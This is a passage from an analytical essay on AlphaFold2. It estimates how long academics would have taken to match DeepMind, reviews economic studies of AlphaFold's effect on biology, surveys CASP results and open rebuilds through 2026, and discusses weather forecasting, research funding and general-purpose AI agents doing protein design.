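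| Attention | Tencent's tFold (2020) | Added attention to a conventional network for predicting distances |
| Two tracks that keep exchanging information | rawMSA, CopulaNet | Passed information one way, from the alignment to the pairs |
| Refining coordinates regardless of orientation | Ingraham's Structured Transformer (2019), SE(3)-Transformers (2020) | Not yet part of a leading prediction program |
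| End-to-end training | RGN and NEMO (2018) | Produced structures, but less accurately than the leading programs |

The MSA Transformer is the closest parallel to AlphaFold2. Although it was not trained to predict structures, *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* reports that it predicted contacts better than trRosetta, particularly for proteins with few known relatives, where AlphaFold2 was also strong. Facebook's researchers seem to have developed the network independently, so the field would probably have had the idea behind it by 2021 even without DeepMind.

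Academic groups had worked on end-to-end training for longer than DeepMind, but in 2018 neither they nor DeepMind could make it competitive. AlQuraishi's RGN predicted the angles of the backbone and built the whole structure from them in milliseconds. A small error in one angle therefore shifted every later part of the chain, and RGN did badly at CASP13. DeepMind tried a similar network in the same round, found that it handled distant parts of the chain poorly, and used it only to make short fragments. NEMO, by John Ingraham and colleagues, folded the chain in about 200 simulated steps, but programs with better evolutionary data outperformed it too.

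Several outside groups were also working on equivariant networks, which treat a structure the same way however it is rotated. Fabian Fuchs and colleagues combined this approach with attention in their SE(3)-Transformers shortly before CASP14. AlQuraishi thinks the paper came too late for DeepMind to have used that exact method. His own group felt scooped, although equivariance contributed only a small part of AlphaFold2's accuracy.

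Counting precedents makes the field look closer to AlphaFold2 than it was. In *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*, AlQuraishi quotes DeepMind's list of seven advances, from processing sequence alignments and residue pairs together to having the network estimate its own accuracy. He names an outside equivalent, the MSA Transformer, for only one of them.

### AlQuraishi's estimates

AlQuraishi has estimated the delay several times. The table counts the last three estimates from CASP14, though he doesn't give an exact starting date.

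| When | Estimate | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | The overall fold right for most targets in about four years | 2022 |
| December 2018, as he recalled it in 2020 | The details right for most targets (GDT_TS above 90) in about ten years | Late 2020s |
| Soon after CASP14 | Ten years for academics to match AlphaFold2 | About 2030 |
| Soon after CASP14, from a friend | Two years | About 2022 |
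| July 2021, after reading DeepMind's paper | At least five to six years | 2026 or later |

DeepMind beat his 2018 forecast by most of a decade, but the rest of the field did not. He had expected the median error to reach 4 Å by 2022, and in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* he judged that the next best group's 2020 results fitted that pace. AlphaFold2's success is therefore no reason to dismiss his forecast for academics.

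His friend's answer made him wonder whether an estimate of ten years was too harsh. After finding far more new ideas in the paper than the talk had suggested, many of them unrelated to computing power, he settled on five to six years. This estimate is an expert's impression rather than a calculation, but he had studied the design more closely than almost anyone outside DeepMind.

The friend's estimate of two years looks too short, because academics would have had to invent the design about as quickly as they copied it. The OpenFold team needed 11 months to release a trained copy, even with DeepMind's paper, code and weights. Baker's laboratory took about two years from the paper's publication to match AlphaFold2 on single proteins, though it was busy with other projects.

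AlQuraishi prefers to judge the universities' own pace by comparing Rosetta at CASP13 with trRosetta at CASP14, because the same laboratory made that advance before anyone outside DeepMind knew about AlphaFold2. RoseTTAFold's advance over trRosetta is a less suitable measure because it includes everything Baker's group learned from DeepMind's talk. He adds that even the earlier comparison overstates the academics' independent progress, since much of the gain came from the first AlphaFold.

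He gives no figures, but a rough estimate is possible. On nearly the same free-modelling targets from CASP13, Baker's server averaged a TM-score of 0.430 in the competition and trRosetta later reached 0.625, a gain of 0.195 between rounds. The review *Protein Structure Prediction: Challenges, Advances, and the Shift of Research Paradigms* reports that at CASP14 the laboratory's main group averaged 0.61 on free-modelling targets and AlphaFold2 averaged 0.84. Closing that gap of 0.23 at a rate of 0.195 every two years would take 2.4 years. If half the earlier gain came from DeepMind's ideas, it would take 4.7 years.

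The second figure is fairly close to AlQuraishi's estimate, but neither is reliable. trRosetta's score didn't come from a blind test, and the comparison is between an automated server and a group that could intervene by hand.

### Extending the trend in CASP scores

Scores from the whole field give another estimate. Lupas and colleagues put the best models for hard targets at a GDT_TS of around 40 before CASP13. At CASP14, the best models from AlphaFold2's rivals scored below 60 on the hardest targets. If we take 60 as the 2020 figure, the field without DeepMind gained 20 points in the four years after the 2016 round, or 5 points a year. At that rate, it would have reached 90 after another (90 − 60)/5 = 6 years, in late 2026.

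This agrees neatly with AlQuraishi, but small changes in the assumptions move the date by years.

| Changed assumption | Years after CASP14 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30/5 = 6 | 2026 |
| The rivals' score in 2020 was 55 | 35/3.75 = 9.3 | 2030 |
| The rivals would have scored 65 on easier targets | 25/6.25 = 4 | 2024 |
| The goal is 80 | 20/5 = 4 | 2024 |
| Half the gain since 2016 came from the first AlphaFold | 30/2.5 = 12 | 2032 |
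| The remaining error shrinks by a third every four years | 4 × ln(40/10)/ln(60/40) = 13.7 | 2034 |

"Below 60" could well mean 55, but Kryshtafovych (2020), one of CASP's organisers, reported that the CASP14 targets were harder than those of earlier rounds, so the scores may understate progress. A goal of 80 is fairer to the academics, because AlphaFold2 itself usually exceeded that level on the hardest targets. The last row is based on the assumption that each further point is harder to gain. The field's distance from a perfect score fell from 60 points to 40 in four years, and the row is calculated as if it keeps falling by a third every four years.

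The table assumes that DeepMind stopped after the first AlphaFold. If DeepMind had never entered, and if half the field's gain came from its ideas, the field would have scored only 50 in 2020. At 2.5 points a year, it would have reached 90 in 2036.

A different measure gives an earlier date. *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* takes the best first model that any group submitted for each free-modelling target. Excluding AlphaFold2, the average TM-score of these models rose from 0.56 in 2016 to 0.69 in 2020. At that rate, the field would have reached AlphaFold2's 0.84 in mid-2025. But no single group had the best model for every target. Baker's group, starting from 0.61, would have reached 0.84 around the end of 2027 at the same rate.

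All these calculations assume steady progress, which CASP has rarely seen. Scores barely moved for about ten years before 2012, and a trend line fitted to those years would never have reached 90. The older kind of network also seemed to be nearing its limit by 2020. The precision of the best program's most confident long-range contacts rose from 26.7% in 2014 to 74.4% in 2018, but was only 75.1% in 2020, though harder targets may hide some progress. The tFold team built a network with 600 residual blocks, nearly three times as many as the first AlphaFold, and found that the extra depth helped only slightly. Universities probably would have needed a new design, not just a larger trRosetta, to reach AlphaFold2's accuracy, and a trend line can't predict when someone would have come up with one.

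AlQuraishi's estimates are for academics, but another company might have put the parts of AlphaFold2 together sooner. Tencent already had one of the best CASP14 servers, and Facebook had the MSA Transformer.

If DeepMind had stopped after the first AlphaFold, the most reasonable estimate of the delay is three to six years. Two years seems too short given how long it took to copy AlphaFold2, and the delay could have exceeded six years if no company had made a serious attempt. If DeepMind had never entered the field, the delay might have been up to two years longer. If it had announced AlphaFold2 without publishing the method, scientists would have had RoseTTAFold within seven months, and the remaining gap between the two would probably have closed in a few years at most.

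### How biologists used the predictions

Economists have measured what changed once biologists had AlphaFold2. DeepMind and its European partner released hundreds of thousands of predicted protein structures in July 2021 and over 200 million a year later. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026) describes the first release as one of the most sharply defined AI shocks in any science, which makes its effects easier to study than most.

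Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, compared how the number of papers grew for proteins with and without an experimental structure before AlphaFold2's predictions were released. They followed about 547,000 proteins in Swiss-Prot, a hand-curated part of UniProt, from 2017 to 2024, and left out papers that report structures. Only about 8% of Swiss-Prot's proteins had an experimental structure before the release. A prediction added little for these "solved" proteins, but it was usually the first detailed structure available for the rest.

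Hill and Stein compared growth rates because the solved proteins started with 9 to 18 times as many papers on average as the unsolved ones. For example, if papers on solved proteins rise from 1,000 to 1,100 a year and papers on unsolved ones from 100 to 134, the growth factors are 1.10 and 1.34. Their ratio is 1.22, so research on unsolved proteins has grown 22% relative to research on solved ones. The statistical model estimates the natural logarithm of this ratio. For one of their measures the estimate was 0.201, and e^0.201 is also about 1.22.

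Research on proteins with unsolved structures rose by 16 to 25% relative to research on those with solved structures, depending on which of three ways papers were counted. By 2024 the rise was 35 to 40%. The two groups had followed similar trends before the release, which supports the comparison. There was more research on what the proteins do, where cells produce them, how they interact and how they relate to disease.

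In one of the papers they counted, Andrea Pauli's laboratory used AlphaFold to identify the protein Tmem81, which nobody had linked to reproduction. The group proposed that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a complex that recognises a protein on the egg, and confirmed this by experiment.

The relative rise doesn't prove that biologists did more research in total, because some may have moved from solved proteins to unsolved ones. Also, only about 2% of protein papers cited any of the main AlphaFold papers by 2024. That is too few to explain a rise of over a third, unless most users don't cite AlphaFold or its influence spreads through other papers. Hill and Stein suspect that many users leave out the citation. The citation rate was about 50% higher for papers on unsolved proteins, as one would expect if AlphaFold caused the shift.

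The database leaves out proteins shorter than 15 amino acids, so they also compared short unsolved proteins on either side of that limit. Research on those with predictions grew about 14-fold relative to the others, but the range for 2024 alone was from 2-fold to 200-fold. This supports the direction of the effect but provides almost no information about its size.

Hill and Stein found no such shift in drug research. They counted published tests of whether small molecules bind to a protein, an early step in finding a drug, and the number did not increase significantly for unsolved proteins. The result is noisy because only 1% of the proteins had any such tests on record and drug companies leave many of theirs unpublished. Hill and Stein suggest that biologists may first have to establish what these proteins do in disease.

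Experimenters kept adding structures to the PDB at about the same rate, but many used AlphaFold to solve them. Molecular replacement, the method that RoseTTAFold's models had helped with, requires a similar structure as a starting point. Before the release, crystallographers used it for just under half of the X-ray structures that resembled nothing in the PDB, and afterwards that share rose by 21 percentage points. By early 2024, an AlphaFold prediction was the reported starting model for over half of the molecular-replacement structures without a close relative in the PDB, compared with about a tenth of those that had a close relative.

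The acknowledgements on the paper's title page name no funder.

### The study that DeepMind paid for

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, asked how scientists who build on AlphaFold2 differ from others. They traced citations through 5 million publications, patents and other records. They compared work linked to AlphaFold2 with ordinary structural biology and with work linked to other leading advances, some using AI and some not. To make the comparison fairer, they matched researchers with similar prior records.

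| Outcome | Work linked to AlphaFold2, compared with ordinary structural biology |
|---|---|
| Experimental structures submitted | 45 to 49% more |
| Papers published | 2.5% more for researchers, 5.1% for laboratories |
| Citations per paper | 28.9% more |
| Chance that a clinical article cites the paper | About double |
| Chance that a patent cites the work | 22.6 to 34.2% higher |

The work also involved proteins less like those already known, which fits Hill and Stein's finding that research moved towards unsolved proteins.

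The 45 to 49% figure is harder to reconcile with the steady total that Hill and Stein found. If AlphaFold2 had made a large share of structural biologists that much more productive, the PDB should have grown visibly faster. A likely explanation is that laboratories that were already productive adopted it more often. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson acknowledge that they can't rule this out and that their design doesn't establish cause and effect. They also treat a citation as a sign of use, which probably overstates how much people relied on the program. Papers that built on other leading advances had similar gains in citations, so part of the advantage may come from working with anything new and important.

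Google DeepMind funded this study, as Innovation Growth Lab's *Impacts of AI in Science* discloses. The lab, which employs both researchers, states that it kept full control of the method and the report. Google DeepMind (2025) cites the results as an independent analysis. The funding doesn't make the results wrong. Hill and Stein's design, however, is better at separating cause from correlation.

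### From the tool's effect to DeepMind's

Both studies examine what changed because scientists had AlphaFold2, but not what would have changed if another group had built something as good a few years later. DeepMind's contribution is the difference between what happened and what would have happened in that case, so calculating it requires an estimate of the delay.

Suppose AlphaFold2 increased research on unsolved proteins by 12% in 2022, 24% in 2023 and 36% in 2024, which roughly matches Hill and Stein's results. These increases add up to 72 percentage points. If an equally good program had arrived two years later, the total by the end of 2024 would have been only 12 points, so DeepMind's head start accounts for the other 60. If the delay had been three years or more, the head start would account for all 72.

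DeepMind's share of the credit shrinks over a longer period. If the effect stays at 36% a year, it adds up to 432 points by the end of 2034. A program arriving four years after AlphaFold2 would have produced 288 of those points, so DeepMind would deserve credit for the other 144, a third of the total, although the studies would measure the same effect from AlphaFold2 in either case.

This is too pessimistic, because it assumes that biologists would have had nothing useful in the meantime. AlQuraishi points out in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that many uses in biology need an accuracy of only 3 or 4 Å. Most CASP targets are also harder to predict than a newly solved structure chosen at random, according to the review *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. Academic programs would have been good enough for many proteins well before they matched AlphaFold2, so some of the benefit would have come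 before then.

The studies also measure the effect of free access. If DeepMind had kept AlphaFold2 secret, biologists would have gained nothing until somebody else built a similar program. An academic group with an equally good program would probably have shared it, but would also have needed enough computing power to predict 200 million structures.

AlQuraishi would still rather have AlphaFold2, but he also sees a drawback in DeepMind's speed. He thinks that if the work had taken ten years instead of four, several laboratories would have published its ideas one by one, along with others that DeepMind never had. Some of those ideas might have helped with problems beyond protein structure. Now that AlphaFold2 exists, researchers find it hard to justify solving the same problem another way, and DeepMind has published only the design that won.

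## Who can build tools of this kind

In December 2020, AlQuraishi tried to work out which problem DeepMind would attempt next. The conditions he listed in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* are a good starting point for asking where else a success like AlphaFold2 is possible and who could achieve it.

### What made protein structure suitable

Protein structure prediction had a clear score, because CASP compared every prediction with a measured structure, and a large public archive of examples from a wide range of proteins. By the late 2010s, most of the remaining difficulty lay in machine learning, so DeepMind needed only some expertise in biology.

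An agreed score matters because most new ideas fail, and a team needs a quick way to find the few that work. OpenFold reached most of its final accuracy early in training, so researchers could probably judge a new design within days. Without an agreed score, they might argue for years about whether a change had helped.

AlQuraishi expected that problems meeting all these conditions would run out quickly. The 2024 round of CASP tested several of his candidates, and *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* reports the results.

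| Problem | Clear score? | Training data | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How proteins fit together | Yes | About a tenth as much as for single proteins, by AlQuraishi's estimate | The best models scored about 0.8 out of 1 for contacts between proteins |
| RNA structure | Yes | 116 new RNA-only structures in the PDB that year | Poor unless the PDB held a related structure |
| Where a small molecule binds to a protein | Yes | Scattered, with much of it in company hands | AlphaFold 3's median error was just over 1 Å on well-known drug targets |
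| How strongly it binds | Yes | Also scattered | Weak |
| Proteins with several shapes | Only in part | Few examples | Accurate new shapes for one target in ten |
| The steps by which a protein folds | No | Almost none | Not tested |

AlQuraishi predicted that protein complexes would be easier to solve than single proteins had been, and accuracy did rise sharply at CASP15 in 2022. Antibodies remained difficult. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that each group solved only about a quarter of the hardest complexes, many of which paired an antibody with its target. The likely reason is a lack of coevolution. Two proteins that have worked together for millions of years carry matching mutations, but the body makes new antibodies to fit each invader. AlphaFold2's success therefore also depended on an evolutionary record, a condition missing from AlQuraishi's list.

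On 42 RNA targets, deep learning did no better than older methods, and CASP's organisers think the main cause is the small number of known RNA structures. Only about one in every hundred structures added to the PDB contains RNA alone.

The groups' rankings of the compounds by binding strength had a Kendall's τ of 0.42, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. If no compounds tie, the groups put (1 + 0.42)/2 = 71% of pairs in the right order. Their predictions didn't improve when the organisers gave the groups the experimental structures and let them try again, so a better structure predictor alone would not have solved this problem.

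For proteins with several shapes, the score is uncertain. A predicted structure that matches no known one may be wrong, or it may be a real shape that nobody has observed yet.

More data could make some of these problems suitable. OpenBind, a British project, aims to produce 500,000 structures of proteins with small molecules attached within five years, nearly three times the number of structures in the whole PDB in 2021. The OpenFold team is working with drug companies to train OpenFold3 on the companies' structures, which will stay private. If that works, a company with better data might build a better tool than a university with a better design, which was not the case in 2020.

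### Who has led since 2021

At CASP15, the first round after DeepMind released AlphaFold2, no group stood far above the rest. *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* (Simpkin, Mesdaghi and colleagues, 2023) ranked 118 groups on single proteins. The top three all used AlphaFold2. UM-TBM, in second place, fed AlphaFold2's predictions into I-TASSER, the folding program from Zhang's laboratory. Yang-Server, in third, chose between AlphaFold2's models and those from a newer version of trRosetta.

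| Round | Leaders on single proteins | Their use of AlphaFold |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | DeepMind | Built it |
| 2022 | PEZYFoldings, UM-TBM, Yang-Server | AlphaFold2 |
| 2024 | Three entries from Jianyi Yang's laboratory | AlphaFold 3 |
| 2026 | Nankai University with the National Supercomputing Centre in Tianjin | Several prediction programs, not named in the announcement |

RoseTTAFold2, from Baker's laboratory, came 28th, the highest place for an entry that did not run AlphaFold2. It borrowed parts of AlphaFold2's published method, so Simpkin and colleagues are generous in calling it entirely independent of AlphaFold2. The best program that used a language model on single sequences came 74th.

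The leaders improved on AlphaFold2 mainly by giving it better alignments, running it many times and choosing well among the results. Other scientists entered an unmodified copy for comparison, and it finished somewhat below the leaders.

DeepMind released AlphaFold 3, which also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules, during the 2024 CASP round. Yang, the first author of trRosetta, adopted it, and *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* ranks entries from his laboratory in the top three places, though they beat AlphaFold 3 by only a small margin. Elofsson (2025), in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, found that AlphaFold 3's advantage over AlphaFold2 on protein complexes disappeared when AlphaFold2 was run enough times. But no group came close to AlphaFold 3 at placing small molecules.

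Physics-based docking, an older approach, helped with antibodies. A team from Boston University and Stony Brook University used a docking program to generate many starting positions, then refined them with AlphaFold. Boston University's *Vajda, Kozakov and colleagues part of CASP-winning team in protein multimers category* describes a wide lead over the field on the antibody targets, although three of the eight still scored poorly.

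The 2026 results came out a few days ago. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, lists first places for the Nankai and Tianjin team on single proteins, on complexes overall and on antibody complexes. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel and picks the best model. The news came from the supercomputing centre itself, and the report gives no scores, so it doesn't show how far the team surpassed AlphaFold 3 or the other entrants.

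Groups outside DeepMind, most of them at universities, have led the CASP rankings since 2022, but at least until 2024 they built their systems around DeepMind's programs. CASP now mostly tests who can best use a good predictor, which takes far fewer resources than inventing one.

### Baker's laboratory and protein design

Baker's laboratory has a better claim to have invented something new. It had long worked on protein design, finding sequences that will fold into useful new shapes. *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion* (Watson, Juergens and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that starts with random noise and gradually removes it until a protein backbone appears. A second network then chooses amino acids to fit the backbone, and AlphaFold2 checks whether the sequence is likely to fold as intended.

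To build RFdiffusion, the group retrained RoseTTAFold, which had already been trained to predict protein structures. This worked much better than training the same network from random weights. The group could do this because it had its own predictor and training code, at a time when DeepMind had released no training code for AlphaFold2. Rebuilding DeepMind's system thus helped the laboratory take the lead in protein design. DeepMind's own program for designing proteins that bind to a target, AlphaProteo, came out more than a year after RFdiffusion.

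The laboratory has since released two successors. The Chinese news report *生成式AI能从原子层面设计蛋白质* (张, 2026) describes RFdiffusion3, which places individual atoms instead of whole amino acids. An enzyme works only if a few atoms sit at exactly the right distances and angles, and the user can now specify these directly. In a computer test on the active sites of 41 known enzymes, RFdiffusion3 beat its predecessor on 37 and ran about ten times as fast. The team also made and tested two of its designs, an enzyme that breaks down a toxic organophosphate and one that cuts a protein fragment linked to a disease, and both worked.

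*Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* reports that the laboratory also published RoseTTAFold All-Atom, which predicts proteins together with other molecules, a few months before AlphaFold 3 appeared. A university group was therefore the first to release a program for this broader task, though AlphaFold 3 became the standard that others tried to match.

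### The open versions of AlphaFold 3

DeepMind published the AlphaFold 3 paper in May 2024 without its code, and other groups began to rebuild the program. Chai Discovery, a start-up, released Chai-1 in September. Wohlwend and others at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1 in November, and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, followed with Protenix within about two months. *OpenFold 3 Pushes Protein AI From Prediction to Design* (Voss, 2026) dates the release of OpenFold3 to October 2025, 17 months after the AlphaFold 3 paper. Clearly surpassing AlphaFold 3 took longer. Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* reports that several earlier claims of better performance failed under independent tests, but that ESMFold2, Protenix-v2 and OpenDDE passed Tamarind's own tests. Tamarind sells access to such models, so it has an interest in the result.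 ESMFold2 was in use by May 2026, two years after AlphaFold 3.

### The end of DeepMind's AlphaFold team

In summer 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had dissolved its AlphaFold team. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* reports that Jumper had announced in June that he was leaving for Anthropic. Other members had left, joined Isomorphic or moved to different projects at Google, many of them more than a year earlier. The public database and prediction server stayed open. Google also announced that Hassabis would step down as head of DeepMind to become chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. His decision to give AlphaFold away had reportedly caused friction within Google because it brought in little money.

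Moult, who co-founded CASP, was not surprised by the break-up. He said DeepMind had picked a problem on which it could clearly prove whether it had succeeded, and it had. Marks, whose 2011 work on coevolution helped prepare the way, asked, "Why would you carry on if you were already done?" Moult also doubted that the break-up would make AlphaFold less useful, because other groups were already continuing the work.

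They are probably right about the existing programs, which other people can now run, retrain and improve. But Moult also named unsolved problems, such as predicting how a protein changes shape. The CASP16 results suggest that groups outside DeepMind are good at extending AlphaFold, but don't show that one of them will make the next advance of that size.

AlQuraishi foresaw something like this in 2020. He thought DeepMind would run out of problems as large and well defined as structure prediction, and would divide its people among smaller projects until it resembled a well-funded group of academic laboratories. DeepMind has since released AlphaMissense and AlphaGenome, which assess genetic mutations, as well as AlphaProteo. In *AlphaFold*, Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025) present AlphaFold as a template for all of science and hope to repeat its success in fusion and the Earth sciences.

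### Weather forecasting

Weather forecasting meets AlQuraishi's conditions at least as well as protein structure prediction did. Every forecast can be scored against the observed weather within days. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, an intergovernmental organisation, provides ERA5, an hourly reconstruction of past global weather, for free. A neural network can learn from ERA5 to predict the next few hours from the current state of the atmosphere, then use each prediction as the starting point for the next.

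DeepMind's GraphCast forecasts global weather in six-hour steps. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) reports that it was more accurate than the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on 90% of 1,380 measures.

Ryan Keisler, as sole author, published a weather-forecasting network similar to DeepMind's GraphCast in February 2022, and Nvidia's FourCastNet came out the same month. Huawei posted Pangu-Weather a few weeks before DeepMind posted GraphCast in late 2022. Because several teams reached this result within a year, it would have come only slightly later without any one of them.

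The public forecasters also caught up quickly. The European centre began running its own network, AIFS, in October 2023, less than a year after the GraphCast preprint, and made it part of its official service in February 2025. The centre already had a supercomputer, the data and permanent staff who knew both weather and software. Few university laboratories have all of these. The centre also had to produce the best forecast it could every day, whereas no public body in biology had to predict protein structures.

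DeepMind still leads in some areas. Its hurricane model's three-day forecasts are about as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026). The US National Hurricane Center uses the model and counts it among its best tools. But DeepMind has no monopoly on the field. Its models also depend on public centres for the atmospheric conditions from which each forecast starts.

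### Public computers, engineers and focused organisations

Judging by the weather centres, public institutions can keep up if they have the right staff and equipment. The main proposals for universities are public computing, permanent research engineers and focused research organisations.

Computing is the easiest requirement for the public sector to buy. Finding AlphaFold2's design took roughly 270,000 GPU-hours by the earlier estimate. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 newer Nvidia GPUs and could supply that many hours in about two days.

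Some evidence suggests that access to large computers helps. The winning team at CASP17 adapted its programs to one of China's Tianhe supercomputers, which can perform a billion billion calculations a second. Stiffler (2026), in *UW protein institute led by Nobel winner unveils its first AI model*, reports that Baker called a computing grant from the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, "transformational" for his institute. If even Baker's institute was short of computing power, smaller groups probably are too. The institute has since released a design model jointly with Nvidia, so private computing can also draw an academic group closer to its supplier. Public machines would avoid that dependence if a group could get enough time on them for experiments that may fail.

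But people cost much more than computing. Suppose a team of 20 works for four years at $300,000 per person per year, including overheads, for a total of $24 million. At $2 per GPU-hour, the 270,000 GPU-hours cost $540,000. Even if the true number of hours were ten times as large, computing would cost less than a quarter as much as staff. These illustrative figures suggest that a programme that pays for processors and leaves staffing to ordinary grants would cover only a small part of the cost.

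Research engineers, like those from Nvidia who helped with OpenFold, address that gap. Staff from the Tianjin centre and Nankai also worked as one team. A university could employ engineers permanently and share them among laboratories, so that their jobs didn't end with each grant. But a shared engineer may spend only a few months on any one problem. AlphaFold2 came from many medium-sized improvements by people who knew the whole system, and shared engineers might not stay on a problem long enough to find them.

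A focused research organisation would keep such a team together. Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues (2022) proposed the idea in *Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups*. Each organisation employs a full-time team for several years to build one tool or dataset that is too large for a university laboratory and not profitable enough for a company. It then closes or hands over its work. DeepMind worked on AlphaFold in much the same way. AlQuraishi supports concerted efforts like DeepMind's for some problems and suggests climate science as a possible field.

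Funders would want milestones, but nobody in 2018 could have promised AlphaFold2 by 2020. DeepMind's team reached a dead end after CASP13, and a cautious funder might have stopped funding the work then. Focused organisations are a safer choice when the steps are known, as they are for collecting data. A team can plan how to measure thousands of RNA structures, and anyone with an idea for a better network could then use the data.

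Testing these tools also costs money, and CASP relies on a US government grant. In July 2025, boboviz (2025), a user of the Rosetta@home message board, reposted a news report that DeepMind would make a one-time gift to keep CASP running for about 12 months. CASP gave DeepMind a clear target and has since let everyone else measure their progress, so letting it lapse would be a poor way to save money.

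For the unsolved problems in biology, data and tests look like the best investments, because their benefits don't depend on choosing the right team. A long-term team is the next priority where both already exist. Computing is necessary, but it's the least likely of these to be the main obstacle.

### When a general model can do the work

All these proposals assume that somebody has to build a specialised tool. In November 2025 Jumper told Kahn that he was somewhat sceptical of language models' ability to design very novel proteins. A year later, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) that its general-purpose models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on the designs showed signs of binding to all five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein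 designs bound to targets* (UA.News, November 2026).

Watson and colleagues had reported a 19% success rate for RFdiffusion, also on five targets. The two rates aren't comparable, because the targets and binding tests differed, but GPT-6, unlike RFdiffusion, was not built for biology. Specialised models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates, so the experiment doesn't show that a general model can replace them. It also doesn't settle Jumper's doubt, which was about proteins very unlike known ones.

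Structure prediction is a stricter test. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested 12 coding agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on the CASP16 proteins, with a time limit and a ban on running other neural networks. With access to sequence and structure databases, the best agent, Anthropic's Fable 5.2, averaged a GDT_TS of 56.9, which usually means the overall fold is right. Without the databases it averaged 24.1, close to the score of a random structure.

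The agents evidently relied heavily on the databases. They came close to AlphaFold 3 when they could find a similar known structure to copy, but scored less than half as much when a search found none. They also had trouble recognising which of their attempts had succeeded. When an agent had made two attempts, standard energy calculations picked the better one barely more often than chance. The agents had no equivalent of AlphaFold2's estimates of its own accuracy, which are among its most useful features.

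The ban on other neural networks makes this a test of what the agents can do unaided. Outside the test, an agent could install and run Boltz or OpenFold3. General models may therefore let more people use specialised tools before they make those tools unnecessary. A biologist who can't write software could ask an agent to run a design program, check the results with a structure predictor and try again.

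Agents could also help build new tools, though the gains in the *AgentFold* experiment were modest. If they become good at this, a small laboratory could get some of the engineering that AlQuraishi thought universities would find hardest to copy. But the laboratory would depend on a few companies for this help, and those companies could run far more agents on the same problem.

### Restricting a tool that others can rebuild

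Baker's laboratory could rebuild much of AlphaFold2 from an outline. That doesn't mean that it, or any other group that followed quickly, could have made the breakthrough first, because making a breakthrough and repeating it require different things.

The speed of replication matters more, though, to anyone who wants to restrict a tool. The gap between DeepMind's disclosure and the first comparable outside program shrank from almost a year for the first AlphaFold to about six months for AlphaFold2 and four for AlphaFold 3. DeepMind still bars outside companies from using AlphaFold 3, but this kept them from using a program of this type for only about six months, because Boltz-1, a similar program, had a licence that allowed commercial use. The ban kept them from getting the highest accuracy for longer, perhaps two years.

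If the method is public, withholding the code and weights only delays replication. Withholding the method as well adds some time, but perhaps not much, since a 30-minute talk was enough to guide RoseTTAFold. Rivals who hear only an announcement still learn that the problem has a solution and is worth their effort. A developer could keep the success secret, but then few people would benefit from the tool, and employees who changed jobs would still take what they knew with them.

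A restriction can last longer if it covers something that rivals can't easily replace. Other groups could rebuild all the AlphaFold programs quickly because the PDB and the sequence collections were public. A model trained on drug companies' private structures would be harder to match, even for a group that knew the design. Limits on computing would have done little to prevent replication, because the training runs were small and are getting cheaper.

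Well-funded specialists produced most of the successful rebuilds. The volunteers who tried to copy AlphaFold2 in early 2021 did not get as far as Baker's laboratory. A restriction can therefore keep a tool from less skilled users, but only until one capable group publishes its own weights, which anyone able to run the program can then use. How long that takes depends on the fastest group willing to publish, and the developer has no control over that group.
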